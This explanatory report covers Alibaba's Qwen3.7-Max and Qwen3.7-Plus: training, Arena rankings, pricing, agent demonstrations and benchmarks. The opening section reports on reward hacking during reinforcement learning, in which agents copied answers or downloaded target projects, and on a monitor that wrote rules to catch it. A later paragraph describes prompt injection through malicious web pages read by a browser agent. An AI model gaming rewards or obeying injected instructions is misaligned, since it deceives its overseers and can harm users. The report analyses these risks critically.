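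Alibaba used Max to look for such behaviour during reinforcement learning on software engineering. Over experiments lasting more than 80 hours, Max retrieved records of training attempts, replayed them and looked for suspicious patterns. It then wrote rules to detect them, checked the rules and searched for counterexamples. For instance, a rule against all downloads would catch an agent that copied the answer, but would also flag one that installed a library it needed. Max could use the second case to narrow the rule.

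Max made more than 10,000 calls during this work. It added 13 rules and flagged 1,618 cases of hacking. Alibaba Cloud says that the flags were accurate and that the monitor kept the rewards stable.

The monitor flagged many attempts, but these figures don't measure how well it worked. Alibaba doesn't say how many attempts Max examined. The flagged share would be about 16% of 10,000 attempts but less than 0.2% of a million. The company also gives no false-alarm rate or estimate of how many hacks the monitor missed. To measure these, people would have to check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged attempts.

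A further risk of using a model to monitor the training of its own family is that it may make the same mistakes as the model being trained. If Max misclassifies a shortcut as legitimate, it is unlikely to write a rule against it. A second monitor from another developer would help. Alibaba did something similar on KernelBench, where it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to look for hacking, but it mentions no such check for the 35-hour kernel run.

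Alibaba guarded against copied answers in testing as well. On the coding benchmark NL2Repo, it blocked commands that tried to download the project the agent was supposed to write.

### What carries over to Qwen3.7-Plus

Alibaba described environment scaling for Qwen3.7 as a whole, but the results it published with that description are for Max. In its June accounts of Plus, Alibaba concentrates on the model's abilities and does not mention environment scaling, the survival games or the reward-hacking monitor. Alibaba Cloud describes Plus as extending the text abilities of Qwen3.7 with better vision while keeping its skills in coding and tool use.

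The closest link between Plus and Max is Alibaba's claim of stable performance across harnesses, which The Standard reports for Plus and which Alibaba had made in almost the same form for Max. Training on mixed harnesses would explain this, but Alibaba has not said that it trained Plus that way. Alibaba Cloud also lists multi-step planning and kernel optimisation among Plus's particular strengths, two of the abilities it had emphasised in Max.

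Plus probably had at least some of this training, since the two models came out within two weeks of each other and Alibaba had already used environment scaling on Qwen3.5, which could read images. It is not known whether Plus went through the same reinforcement learning as Max, a smaller version of it, or a separate programme with more screen-based tasks.

Alibaba has not said what it means by "built on". If Alibaba made Plus by adding vision to a finished Qwen3.7 text model, it gave up the early fusion of Qwen3.5 and returned to the method of Qwen3-VL. If Plus only inherited the text data and training methods of its generation, Alibaba could have kept early fusion.

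Alibaba also has not said how much of the agent training took place on screens. In its internal test QwenWorldBench, a model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent. The test covers Android, operating systems and websites, along with terminals and software projects. Alibaba grades the predictions against feedback from real environments, so it evidently has environments of these kinds, but it may not have used them to train Plus.

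Alibaba has not published the parameter count, full architecture or training data of either model. LMSYS reported that the 3.7 generation kept Qwen3.5's mixture of attention mechanisms, but its report does not give Plus's size, number of experts or training data.

### The previews on Arena

CnTechPost's *Alibaba hints Qwen3.7 AI model launch to step up AI race* (2026) reported that Qwen3.7-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Plus-Preview were publicly available before the summit on Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot site, and on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

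Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one about 64%.

Arena announced the first results on 18 May. According to SuanNi's *Qwen 3.7 Debuts*, the Max preview ranked 13th for text and was the only Chinese model in the top 15, behind versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. It ranked higher in mathematics (7th) and coding (10th). The Plus preview ranked 16th for vision. Alibaba ranked fifth among laboratories for vision, in a list that counts each company's models as a single entry.

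The ranks came while Arena was changing which votes it counted. On 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These included more long, difficult and coding-related requests. Arena corrected the new votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It warned that scores could shift slightly over the following month as it added older votes.

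In a 14 May changelog entry, Arena recorded adding the Max preview to both the text and vision rankings, although the released Max accepts only text. The vision listing may have been meant for the Plus preview, which Arena later removed from that ranking.

A rank on Arena can fall quickly as companies add new models. By early August the Max preview was 22nd for text with 1,475 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The leader, Claude Fable 5, had 1,509. By the formula above, people would prefer the leader's answer in about 55% of comparisons, so the 21 places between the models reflected a fairly small difference in votes. Arena replaced the Plus preview in the vision ranking with the released Qwen3.7-Plus on 24 June.

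## 2 June 2026: release, specification and price of Qwen3.7-Plus

The version of Qwen3.7-Plus that Alibaba released is about a week older than its announcement. Alibaba Cloud dates the snapshot 26 May 2026.

Sources differ by a day on the launch date. TMTPOST and The Standard give Tuesday 2 June. The consultancy Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Plus* (2026) gives 1 June, and traeai's *Alibaba Cloud Announces Qwen 3.6 Plus Free Trial*, a page that collects news about the company, lists Qwen's launch post on X under that date too. Time zones probably explain the difference, because the morning of 2 June in China is still the evening of 1 June in the United States. Qwen's own blog post is dated 21 May, which Digital Applied treats as an internal date because outside coverage consistently places the release in the first days of June.

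### How much the model moved Alibaba's shares

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 6.84% after the announcement, according to The Standard. They closed up 6.6% at HK$130.90, according to the financial news site 財華香港網. The stock-market site Parameter (2026) attributed the rise to the new model and to a sponsorship deal with UEFA, European football's governing body.

Most technology shares in Hong Kong rose that day, though. The Hang Seng Index gained 2.5%, its biggest daily rise in nearly two months, and the Hang Seng Tech Index gained 4.7%. RTHK's *HK stocks surge on Tencent and Meituan gains* (2026) does not mention Alibaba. Tencent rose 10.5% after the Financial Times reported that the company was closer to launching an AI agent in its messaging app WeChat. Meituan, a food delivery company, rose 9.3% after publishing its results. JD.com, Alibaba's e-commerce rival, gained 6.85%,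 slightly more than Alibaba, although 財華香港網 lists no news about JD.com among the causes of the rally.

A simple way to separate a company's own news from the market's movement is to subtract the rise that the market alone would predict:

excess = r_A − β · r_M

Here r_A is the change in Alibaba's share price and r_M is the change in the technology index. β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the index moves by 1%. If β is 1, the excess is 6.6 − 4.7, or about 1.9 percentage points. If β is 1.2, it is only about 0.9. (Both values of β are assumptions, and Alibaba's own weight in the index makes the excess look slightly smaller than it was.)

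A gap of that size is ordinary for Alibaba's shares. On 11 June they fell 5.37% while the technology index fell 1.46%, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026), so they trailed the index by almost four points.

The UEFA deal is a weak explanation for the rest, because Alibaba Group (2026) announced it on Friday 29 May and investors in Hong Kong had all of Monday to react before Tuesday's rise. Qwen3.7-Plus may therefore have added a point or two to the share price, but the figures are also consistent with no effect.

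The gains faded quickly. Parameter reported that Alibaba's shares were up more than 6% in New York before trading opened, but MarketBeat (2026) put the gain at 4.1% by midday. By 4 June the Hang Seng had fallen to 25,253 (中金在线, *港股收评*, 2026), below its level before the rally.

### Inputs, limits and built-in features

Qwen3.7-Plus accepts text, images and video but outputs only text, so an agent that needs to produce pictures has to call another model. In the week of the launch, Alibaba released an open-source command-line tool that gives agents access to more than 150 models on Model Studio, including its video generators, according to Alibaba Cloud. With that tool, an agent running Qwen3.7-Plus could write a web page and use a different model to generate the illustrations.

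Alibaba Cloud lists a context window of 1,000,000 tokens. An answer can have up to 131,072 tokens, and in thinking mode the model can also write up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning limit is twice the answer limit, so Alibaba evidently counts reasoning and answer tokens separately.

A single request cannot use all of these limits if the input, reasoning and answer share the window, as they do in most models. The maximum input in thinking mode is 983,616 tokens, which would leave only 16,384 for the reasoning and answer. To leave room for the longest possible reasoning and answer, a developer would have to keep the input below about 607,000 tokens. Alibaba's GUI-Plus guide gives a figure of 6,743 tokens per screenshot. At that rate, the maximum input would hold about 145 screenshots, although Qwen3.7-Plus may encode images differently.

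Digital Applied reported an output limit of 65,536 tokens at launch, half the figure Alibaba Cloud later listed. Alibaba may have raised the limit, or the early listings may have been wrong. The difference matters most for long files. An 8,000-line program, at an assumed 12 tokens per line, would take 96,000 tokens and fit in one answer only under the higher limit.

The model supports function calling, which lets developers define their own tool calls. Model Studio also offers built-in web search and structured outputs, which are replies in a fixed format that another program can read. The availability of these features depends on the region. In Virginia, Alibaba offers services labelled "Global" and "US", and the US one has neither web search nor structured outputs.

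Researchers who use the dated snapshot to get repeatable results also face much lower rate limits on Alibaba Cloud. In Singapore, the snapshot is limited to 60 requests and one million tokens per minute, compared with 15,000 requests and five million tokens for the undated name. At 50,000 tokens per request, the snapshot would reach its token limit at about 20 requests per minute.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

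In Alibaba Cloud's sample code, the model's reply arrives in two parts, `reasoning_content` for the reasoning and `content` for the answer. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.7-Plus also has the `preserve_thinking` setting from Qwen3.6-Plus, which lets developers keep the reasoning in the conversation.

Even with the setting off, the model keeps its reasoning while it works on the latest user message. If a user asks an agent to compare three flights and the agent makes 20 tool calls, it can still use its reasoning from the first call when it makes the twentieth. If the user then writes "book the best one", Model Studio drops that reasoning. The model still has its earlier answer, but it may have lost its reason for rejecting a flight, such as a very short connection.

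Digital Applied says the setting prevents a reset at every tool call, whereas Alibaba Cloud says the loss occurs when there is a new user message. The effect could be the same in a harness that sends each new screenshot as a user message, so developers of screen agents have a particular reason to turn the setting on.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar features. Anthropic returns blocks of reasoning that a developer can send back, and OpenAI passes encrypted reasoning between turns, according to Digital Applied.

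### Using software written for other models

Model Studio accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic designed for their own models. Alibaba Cloud's example for Qwen3.6-Plus uses OpenAI's Python library and changes only the address, access key and model name, so the rest of an existing program can stay largely the same.

The Decoder confirms that Qwen3.7-Plus supports the Anthropic format. This format lets users run Qwen models in Claude Code, the coding harness that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Users enter Alibaba's address, an Alibaba key and the name of a Qwen model, then start Claude Code with the usual command.

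Compatibility makes it easy to try Qwen or to leave it. It covers only the format of requests, so a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with Qwen. Some features also need extra code. In the OpenAI-style example, `preserve_thinking` goes in a separate field for additional settings and is off by default, so a developer who changes only the address, key and model name will not get it.

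### What a million tokens cost

Digital Applied reported a launch price of $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. These rates apply to requests with up to 256,000 input tokens, and longer requests cost three times as much per token.

Alibaba Cloud lists its prices in yuan. The table shows its Singapore prices converted at 7.495 yuan to the dollar, the rate at which the input price equals $0.40. All prices are per million tokens.

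| Type of token | Up to 256k input | Above 256k input |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Output | $1.60 | $4.80 |
| Implicit cache read | $0.08 | $0.24 |
| Explicit cache creation | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Explicit cache read | $0.04 | $0.12 |

The output price appears to be $1.60, not the $2.40 that The Decoder gives. In Alibaba Cloud's list, output costs four times as much as input in every region with a listed price, which fits $1.60, whereas $2.40 would be six times the input price. Digital Applied also found $1.60 on OpenRouter, which resells access to models, and at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Output from Max therefore cost about 4.7 times as much as output from Plus, rather than the three times that The Decoder calculated.

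The higher rate for inputs above 256,000 tokens appears, from the price list, to apply to the whole request. If so, an input of 250,000 tokens costs $0.10, while one of 270,000 costs $0.32. At 6,743 tokens each, 38 screenshots are enough to reach the higher rate. Using the full million-token window is therefore much more expensive than the basic price suggests, and discarding an agent's old screenshots well before the window is full can save money.

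Alibaba charges 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output in Beijing and, under the "Global" label, in Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo. This is about a third less than in Singapore. In Beijing, it also offers half-price batch processing from a file, which suits many independent jobs, such as captioning 10,000 photographs. Batch processing is of little use to an agent that needs the result of one step before choosing the next.

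### Why caching matters to an agent

With each new request, an agent usually resends the instructions and all its earlier steps, along with one new observation. A cache lets the service reuse its earlier processing of the repeated part, and Alibaba charges less for that part.

With implicit caching, the service automatically detects repeated material and charges 20% of the input price for what it reuses. With explicit caching, the developer marks the material to store. Storing it costs 125% of the input price, and each later read costs 10%. Digital Applied noted that reports gave the cached price as either $0.08 or $0.04 and advised treating it as a range. Both figures are probably correct, since they match the prices for implicit caching and explicit cache reads respectively.

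Explicit caching is cheaper than implicit caching once a block of text is reused at least three times, even if the implicit cache always works. If the block costs 1 unit to send normally, sending it once and reusing it n times costs 1.25 + 0.1n units with an explicit cache and 1 + 0.2n units with an implicit one.

Both kinds normally require the beginning of the request to stay the same. But the GUI-Plus sample harness shortens all but the last four turns to save tokens, and each time it shortens a turn, the service has to process everything from that point on again at full price. Since cached input costs a fifth as much, leaving the history untouched can be cheaper than trimming it, at least until the request approaches 256,000 tokens.

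At these prices, using `preserve_thinking` to send 2,000 tokens of old reasoning costs $0.0008 per request, or $0.00016 from an implicit cache. Generating them again costs $0.0032, assuming that Alibaba charges for reasoning at the output rate. The setting therefore pays for itself if it saves the model from repeating that reasoning at least once every four requests, or once every twenty with caching. Even when it doesn't save money, it may be worthwhile if it improves the model's decisions.

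### The cost of a thousand calls

Consider an agent that makes 1,000 calls, each with 50,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. These loads are assumptions, but input usually far exceeds output when an agent reads screenshots. The total is 50 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens:

50 × $0.40 + 1.5 × $1.60 = $20.00 + $2.40 = $22.40

If the service reads 90% of the input from an implicit cache, the bill falls to about a third:

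45 × $0.08 + 5 × $0.40 + 1.5 × $1.60 = $3.60 + $2.00 + $2.40 = $8.00

The same number of tokens would cost $136.25 without caching on Qwen3.7-Max, which charges $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output. Max cannot read the screenshots, so this comparison applies only to text. A post that traeai collected mentions a temporary 50% discount on Max. That would cut the bill to about $68, still three times that of Plus.

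Output accounts for only 11% of the uncached bill but 30% of the cached one, so the length of the model's replies has a larger effect on the bill as caching improves. Outside testers found that Qwen3.7-Plus produces a lot of output. If each reply had 4,500 tokens instead of 1,500, the cached bill would rise by 60%, from $8.00 to $12.80.

Digital Applied compares Plus with two cheaper Chinese models, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last column gives the uncached cost of the same 1,000 calls.

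| Model | Input per million | Output per million | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $7.42 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $16.80 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $0.40 | $1.60 | $22.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 | $7.50 | $136.25 |

Plus was cheap for a model that could operate a screen, but it was not the cheapest model available. Digital Applied lists both rivals as text-only, which would rule them out for work with screenshots. For text alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a third as much as Plus. (It is a cheaper model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Alibaba used in its kernel comparison.)

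The MiniMax price is less certain. Digital Applied calls it a list price, but also quotes Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat, who wrote that Plus cost slightly more than M3's "limited-time discount pricing". If $0.30 was the discounted rate, M3's normal price may have been higher than Plus's.

These figures don't measure the cost of a finished task, because models divide text and images into tokens differently and need different numbers of steps. A model with lower token prices can cost more per task if it needs twice as many steps.

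### Reaction to the closed licence

News reports on the launch gave little space to the licence. The Decoder mentioned the lack of open weights in one sentence, and TMTPOST called the technology proprietary. Digital Applied objected to this treatment because it considered the licence the most consequential part of the release. Alibaba had built Qwen's position on models that companies could download and run themselves, it argued, and Airbnb had reportedly adopted an earlier open Qwen model.

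Alibaba's Max and Plus tiers were both already closed by April, so a company that followed its releases had little reason to expect an open Qwen3.7-Plus. Digital Applied therefore exaggerates how far the release departs from Alibaba's habit of publishing weights.

The practical objection is stronger, because without the weights a company cannot run the model on a network cut off from the internet or keep using a version that Alibaba withdraws. It also cannot adapt the model to its own software, since Alibaba Cloud lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) as unsupported for the snapshot. These limits apply to any closed model, but an agent that works through screenshots adds a privacy problem. A screenshot taken to find one button may also show an open email or a customer's address, and the harness sends the whole image to Alibaba's service.

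Digital Applied advised companies that must host their own models to choose MiniMax M3 or DeepSeek V4, which both have open weights. According to its listing, this would mean giving up the ability to read screens. It also warned these companies not to plan around rumours that Alibaba would publish an open version of Qwen3.7 between July and September. Alibaba had neither confirmed nor denied the rumours.

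## How Qwen3.7-Plus operates screens and what Alibaba's demonstrations showed

Alibaba Cloud describes the ability to work as a hybrid agent as the main distinguishing feature of Qwen3.7-Plus in its documentation. In three demonstrations Qwen posted on X, the model built a vocabulary app, copied Apple's Stocks app and bought a cloud server. PulseAugur's *Alibaba Qwen3.7-Plus shows multimodal and text performance gains* lists the first two as hybrid agents and the third as a browser agent. Alibaba ran all these demonstrations itself, as well as another group of puzzles, drawings and web pages that Alibaba Cloud calls visual programming.

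### Writing code in a terminal and checking it on a screen

Suppose an agent is building an app that shows an English word and four possible meanings. It writes the code to a file with one command, then compiles and installs the app with another. If the code doesn't compile, the terminal shows the line number of the error, so the agent can fix it without a screenshot. Once the app is running, the agent looks at the screen, taps an answer and looks again. If nothing has changed, it returns to the terminal, searches the code for that button and finds that the button was never connected to the function that marks answers. It corrects the line, rebuilds the app and taps again.

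A text-only model such as Qwen3.7-Max can write and compile the app, but it needs a person or another model to describe the screen, and that description may leave out important details. Qwen3.7-Plus can compare the screenshot with the code directly.

Most code tests call one part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. A test of the vocabulary app might submit the right meaning of "apple" to the marking function and check that the function accepts it. The test doesn't check the layout or the buttons, so it will pass even if nobody can use the app.

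| Fault in the app | Test of the marking function | Check through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer buttons do nothing | Passes | Finds the fault |
| The phone's keyboard covers "Next" | Passes | Finds the fault |
| White text on a white card | Passes | Finds the fault |
| One correct answer counts as wrong | Finds the fault if it includes that word | Finds the fault if the agent reaches that word |
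| The app stores passwords unencrypted | Passes | Misses the fault |

Developers already use scripts that press buttons by their internal names and read the resulting text. Those scripts catch dead buttons, but one that only reads the text won't detect that white letters on a white card are invisible. An agent with vision can also notice faults that nobody thought to write a script for.

A code test can check thousands of words in a second, however, while each look at the screen takes a slow model call and several thousand tokens. A sensible agent would use code to test the marking of every word, and the screen to work through a few complete sessions as a learner would.

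Screen checks also introduce errors. If the agent misses a button by a few pixels, it may conclude that the working button is broken and start to "repair" correct code. And when the same model writes and inspects the app, it can miss its own misunderstanding of the request. If the user wanted a quiz that repeats difficult words more often and the model built a random one, the quiz will pass the model's inspection.

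### Eleven hours on a vocabulary app

In the longest demonstration, an agent system using Qwen3.7-Plus built an app for learning English vocabulary. According to The Decoder, the agent wrote a requirements document, generated the code and installed the app. It then created test cases and tested the app through its interface, running several scenarios in parallel. Alibaba Cloud says the agent also updated the documentation and upgraded the app to a new version.

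Qwen reports that the run lasted more than 11 hours and produced more than 10,000 lines of code over more than 1,000 calls to the model. That averages about one call every 40 seconds and ten lines of code per call. In the 35-hour kernel run, Max made a tool call about every 109 seconds on average. The time between calls varies a lot because some commands finish instantly, others take minutes, and parallel tests can make several calls at once.

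At 12 tokens per line, 10,000 lines of code come to about 120,000 tokens, which would just fit within the model's limit for a single answer. Most of the thousand calls were therefore probably spent reading files, running tests, looking at the app and rewriting code. At $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, 1,000 calls of the size in the cost example above would have cost $22.40, or $8.00 with most of the input cached.

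The agent could not have kept everything it saw in its context. Even if only one call in five added a screenshot, at 6,743 tokens each, 200 screenshots would take about 1.35 million tokens, more than the context window holds. The harness must have dropped or shortened older material, or split the work into separate conversations. The requirements document probably mattered because an agent nine hours into the work can reread a file that specifies 20 words per lesson, even if the original request is no longer in its context.

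WinBuzzer points out that an agent running for this long needs to recover from errors, beyond giving a single correct answer. A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Let e be the chance that a call introduces a serious error, c the share of those errors that the agent later finds and repairs, and n the number of calls. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing with none left is:

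P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With n = 1,000 and e = 1%, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a 37% chance of finishing with none left, and one that repairs 99% has a 90% chance. With no repairs, the chance is about one in 23,000. This calculation is too strict for a vocabulary app, which can contain several faults and still be useful, but it explains why an agent might spend most of a long run on testing.

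Neither Alibaba Cloud nor The Decoder reports how many times the team attempted the task, how detailed the first instruction was or whether anyone stepped in. One success is much weaker evidence of reliability if it took many attempts. An agent that succeeds with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of at least one success in k attempts, so an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten.

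*Qwen 3.7 Plus (1m)* (2026), an outside evaluation by an individual, found that kind of inconsistency on shorter jobs. It gave the model 151 coding tasks, with three attempts at each. The model solved 43 tasks at least once but only 28 all three times. A recording of one successful attempt would not show whether the task was one of those 28 or one of the 15 the model solved only some of the time.

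The line count is also a poor measure of quality. Ten thousand lines could include tests, repeated code and unneeded features, and an experienced programmer might build the same app with far fewer. The agent wrote its own test cases, so they probably miss the same situations it overlooked when building the app. A person who had not seen the code could write better tests from the requirements alone.

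The new version may be the most informative part of the run, because changing a program without breaking it is harder than writing one from scratch. For example, if the first version stores a plain list of words and the second adds a review date for each word, the second has to convert the old lists or existing users will lose their progress. Alibaba Cloud and The Decoder don't describe what changed between versions or who asked for the change. They also don't link to the code or a log of the run, which would let outsiders install both versions and check whether the update broke anything.

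### Copying Apple's Stocks app

In the second demonstration, the agent recreated Stocks, Apple's macOS app for viewing share prices and charts. It used the original to learn how the interface was organised and wrote a copy in SwiftUI, Apple's framework for describing interfaces in code. It then connected the copy to an outside service for live prices, compiled it, opened it and ran ten functional tests.

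The agent had to operate Stocks because a single screenshot does not show how the app behaves. The first screen might show a list of companies and a chart of one day's prices. Clicking another company shows that the chart and the figures below it change together, and choosing "1 year" shows how the labels change. In OSWorld's decision process, each click reveals part of the state that was missing from the previous observation.

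The Decoder reports that the agent parsed the structure of the interface, but doesn't explain how. The agent may have used only the pixels, or it may have read the text version of the interface that macOS provides, mainly for screen readers, with entries such as "button: Search". Reading those entries requires much less visual skill, so if the agent relied on them, it might do worse in a program that lacks them.

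Connecting the live data required code. The service returns prices as text, and the app has to request the right company's price, extract the right number and display it in the right place. A code test could confirm that the number arrived, but looking at the finished window would show whether the app had put it beside the wrong company.

Alibaba Cloud reports that the copy passed all ten tests, including price loading, switching between stocks, views over different periods, search and filtering, and the detailed panels. These are the main things a user would try, so passing them means the copy worked, in addition to looking convincing.

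Ten tests are still a small sample. If a share f of an app's functions were broken, ten functions picked at random would all pass with probability (1 − f)¹⁰, which is about 11% when a fifth are broken. At 95% confidence, ten random passes would rule out only an app with more than about 26% of its functions broken. These tests were probably not random either, since anyone listing ten tests for a stock app would start with the functions that everyone expects to work.

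The agent ran the tests itself, but it is unclear whether it also wrote them. The ten passes are stronger evidence if Alibaba's engineers wrote the tests in advance than if the agent chose them after seeing what its app could do. Independent testers would also want to check what happens when a price service stops responding, whether the app accounts for exchanges closing on different holidays, and whether a saved list of companies is still there after a restart. None of the tests that Alibaba Cloud names covers these cases.

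The tests it names also don't measure how closely the copy matched the original. A copy could load every price correctly and still have the wrong spacing, colours or chart scale. Putting both apps in the same state and comparing screenshots would measure that directly.

A stock tracker is a fairly easy test. Open-source Mac apps that show live share prices exist, so the model may have learned from similar code in training, and the user knows exactly what the finished app should look like. An unfamiliar program with its own rules, such as a hospital's scheduling system, would better test how much the agent learned by exploring the interface.

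### Qwen for Chrome buys a server

Qwen for Chrome is an extension that adds a Qwen sidebar to Google's browser. With the user's permission, the model can switch into agent mode and operate the page itself, clicking, typing, moving between pages and checking the result. In the third demonstration, it bought a virtual server, a share of a data-centre machine rented as if it were a separate computer.

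The agent was told to buy the cheapest server available. It had to choose the storage and a disk image, which contains the operating system the server starts with. It also configured the security groups, the rules for which network traffic can reach the server. According to Alibaba Cloud, it handled price changes and stock limits along the way. It later resized and maintained the server.

Handling the price and stock changes is the most impressive part. A script that always clicks the third row of a price table will buy the wrong server when the rows change order. The agent has to notice when an option has sold out and compare the remaining ones again. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes how Alibaba combined simulated environments with a large number of real phones for the later Qwen-UI-Agent, which suggests that simulations alone did not prepare agents well enough for this kind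 of change.

But the website was probably Alibaba's own, because Alibaba Cloud calls the purchase an ECS server, after its Elastic Compute Service. The model may therefore have seen the same pages or their instructions in training, and buying a server from Amazon or Google would have been a harder test. Cloud companies, including Alibaba, also offer command-line tools that work well for buying servers, since naming the exact server type in a command avoids the risk of clicking on the wrong row. A browser agent is more useful on sites without such tools, like a small supplier's order page.

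#### What the user agreed to

The Decoder mentions only one permission, for switching into agent mode. Alibaba Cloud says the agent did the later resizing and maintenance "without user intervention". Neither mentions a separate approval at checkout, although the user may have given one.

Permission to operate a browser is much broader than permission to spend a particular sum. If the cheapest server, at $5 a month, sells out before the agent can pay, the next cheapest might cost $9. Buying that one would still follow the instruction to buy the cheapest server available, but the user might have preferred to wait. "Cheapest" is also ambiguous. A one-year contract at $4 a month has a lower monthly price than a monthly plan at $5, but commits the user to $48.

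On the cheapest server, a wrong choice would cost a few dollars. A larger server at $0.50 an hour, bought by mistake, would cost $365 if nobody noticed for a month. If the agent made a mistake of that size in 1% of purchases, the average loss would be $3.65 per purchase. Having an employee paid $60 an hour spend ten seconds checking the order costs about $0.17, so asking for approval at the checkout would be worthwhile even if such mistakes were ten times rarer.

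Steps that involve no payment may be the riskiest. A security rule that opens remote login to the whole internet could let an attacker in, and a break-in can cost far more than the server. Resizing a server can require a restart, which would take a customer's website offline. Deleting a disk can permanently destroy data. Alibaba Cloud does not list the maintenance operations the agent performed, so it is hard to judge how much the company trusted the model in the demonstration.

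GMagazine reports that Model Studio has guardrails to keep autonomous tools within preset limits. Such limits would reduce these risks if they also applied to the browser extension. For instance, a company could allow an agent to buy servers for up to $20 a month but require a person to approve any deletion or change to a security rule. It could also have the agent log in with an account that lacks permission to delete disks, which would prevent the agent from deleting them even if the model ignored its instructions.

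A browser agent faces another danger because it reads pages that other people wrote. A malicious page can contain instructions to open another site or reveal information, and the agent may treat them as part of the user's request. The risk is lower in a cloud company's own console than on the open web, where a user who has granted general permission once may not be watching.

The purchase, like the vocabulary app, has no published success rate. A useful test would repeat the purchase, perhaps 100 times, with different prices, stock and starting pages. It would count wrong purchases separately from cases where the agent stopped and asked for help, since a wrong purchase costs money and stopping takes a few minutes of the user's time.

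### Puzzles, drawings and web pages

In the fourth group, Qwen3.7-Plus solved mazes, jigsaws and spot-the-difference puzzles by writing programs. Alibaba Cloud says the model converts a visual problem into code that it can run.

A maze shows why this helps. The program can turn the picture into a grid, treating dark pixels as walls and light ones as paths. It numbers the entrance 0, its open neighbours 1, their unnumbered open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the exit. Following the numbers back down from the exit gives a shortest route. A program can number all 3,600 squares of a 60-by-60 maze almost instantly, while a model tracing the route in words could easily lose its place.

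For a spot-the-difference puzzle, a program can subtract one picture from the other:

D(x, y) = |A(x, y) − B(x, y)|

A and B are the brightness of the two pictures at (x, y), and D is large where they differ. The model can then look at the bright patches in D and identify the missing hat or the extra bird. But if one picture is shifted a pixel to the left, D will be bright along nearly every edge, so the program has to align the pictures first.

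Code works from the original pixels, whereas the model receives an image only after an encoder has compressed it into visual tokens. This is a practical advantage, but solving a maze with a program is weaker evidence of good visual perception, because the program does most of the detailed image analysis. The model still has to recognise the kind of puzzle, choose a method and notice if the program misread a faint wall. Scores on visual tests are therefore comparable only if the models had the same access to code.

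Alibaba Cloud doesn't report how many puzzles the model tried or failed. A few successes on clean, computer-drawn mazes would mean less than a consistent record on crooked phone photographs. A program can confirm that a route through a maze never crosses a wall, so Alibaba could have tested thousands of puzzles without checking the answers by hand.

The model also produced drawings from images and videos in SVG, a format that stores a picture as text describing its shapes. The line `<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>` draws a red circle. A simple logo can come out exactly right, and a designer can later change its colour by editing one word, but a photograph of a crowd has too much detail for a short list of shapes. With a video, the model also has to work out the movement, such as a ball crossing the picture in two seconds, and write it as an animation.

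Building a web page from a reference design requires more guesswork than copying Stocks, where the agent could operate the original. A picture of an online shop shows an "Add to basket" button but not what happens after a click, and it shows the page at only one width. The model has to invent the rest, so two very different pages could both match the reference.

Alibaba has an internal test, QwenWebBench, for judging pages like these on a larger scale. According to Qwen's notes on Qwen3.6-27B, the test automatically renders the page a model has written and has a multimodal model judge both the code and the appearance. It covers seven categories, including games, animation and SVG, and turns the judgements into Elo ratings, like those on Arena. The ratings show which model's pages the judge prefers, but not how many of the pages work, because a shop with a dead button can still beat a worse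 one. To measure that, a separate agent could attempt ten ordinary tasks on each page, such as filtering by price or removing an item from the basket.

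## Launch benchmarks against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Chinese rivals

Alibaba published launch scores for Qwen3.7-Plus on more than forty tests. By its figures, the model clearly led its American rivals at finding targets on a screen and at simple visual puzzles. It matched or nearly matched the best of them on desktop tasks and several coding tests. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 at tool use and on the hardest reasoning questions.

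The American rivals were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main Chinese rivals were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Alibaba's tables label some of these models "Max" or "xhigh", meaning they were set to reason at length. "Opus 4.6 Max" therefore refers to a setting of Opus, not to Alibaba's Max tier.

All scores in the table below are vendor-reported. Most appear in Digital Applied's copy of the launch tables. The others come from the video *Qwen 3.7 Plus for Free*, Build Fast with AI's *Qwen3.7-Plus Review* (2026), and nextgengadgetsai's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* (2026), which reposts a VentureBeat article.

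| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.7-Plus | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Pro | Find a small target in professional software | 79.0 | Gemini 68.1, GPT-5.4 67.4, Opus 49.5 |
| AndroidWorld | Finish tasks in phone apps | 81.0 | Gemini 70.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Finish tasks on a desktop computer | 73.3 | GPT-5.4 75.0 |
| BabyVision | Solve basic visual and spatial puzzles | 64.7 | Gemini 55.9, GPT-5.4 53.1, Opus 12.6 |
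| RealWorldQA | Answer questions about photographs of everyday scenes | 86.9 | Opus 73.9 |
| MMBC | Answer questions that combine images and web search | 46.3 | Opus 46.3 |
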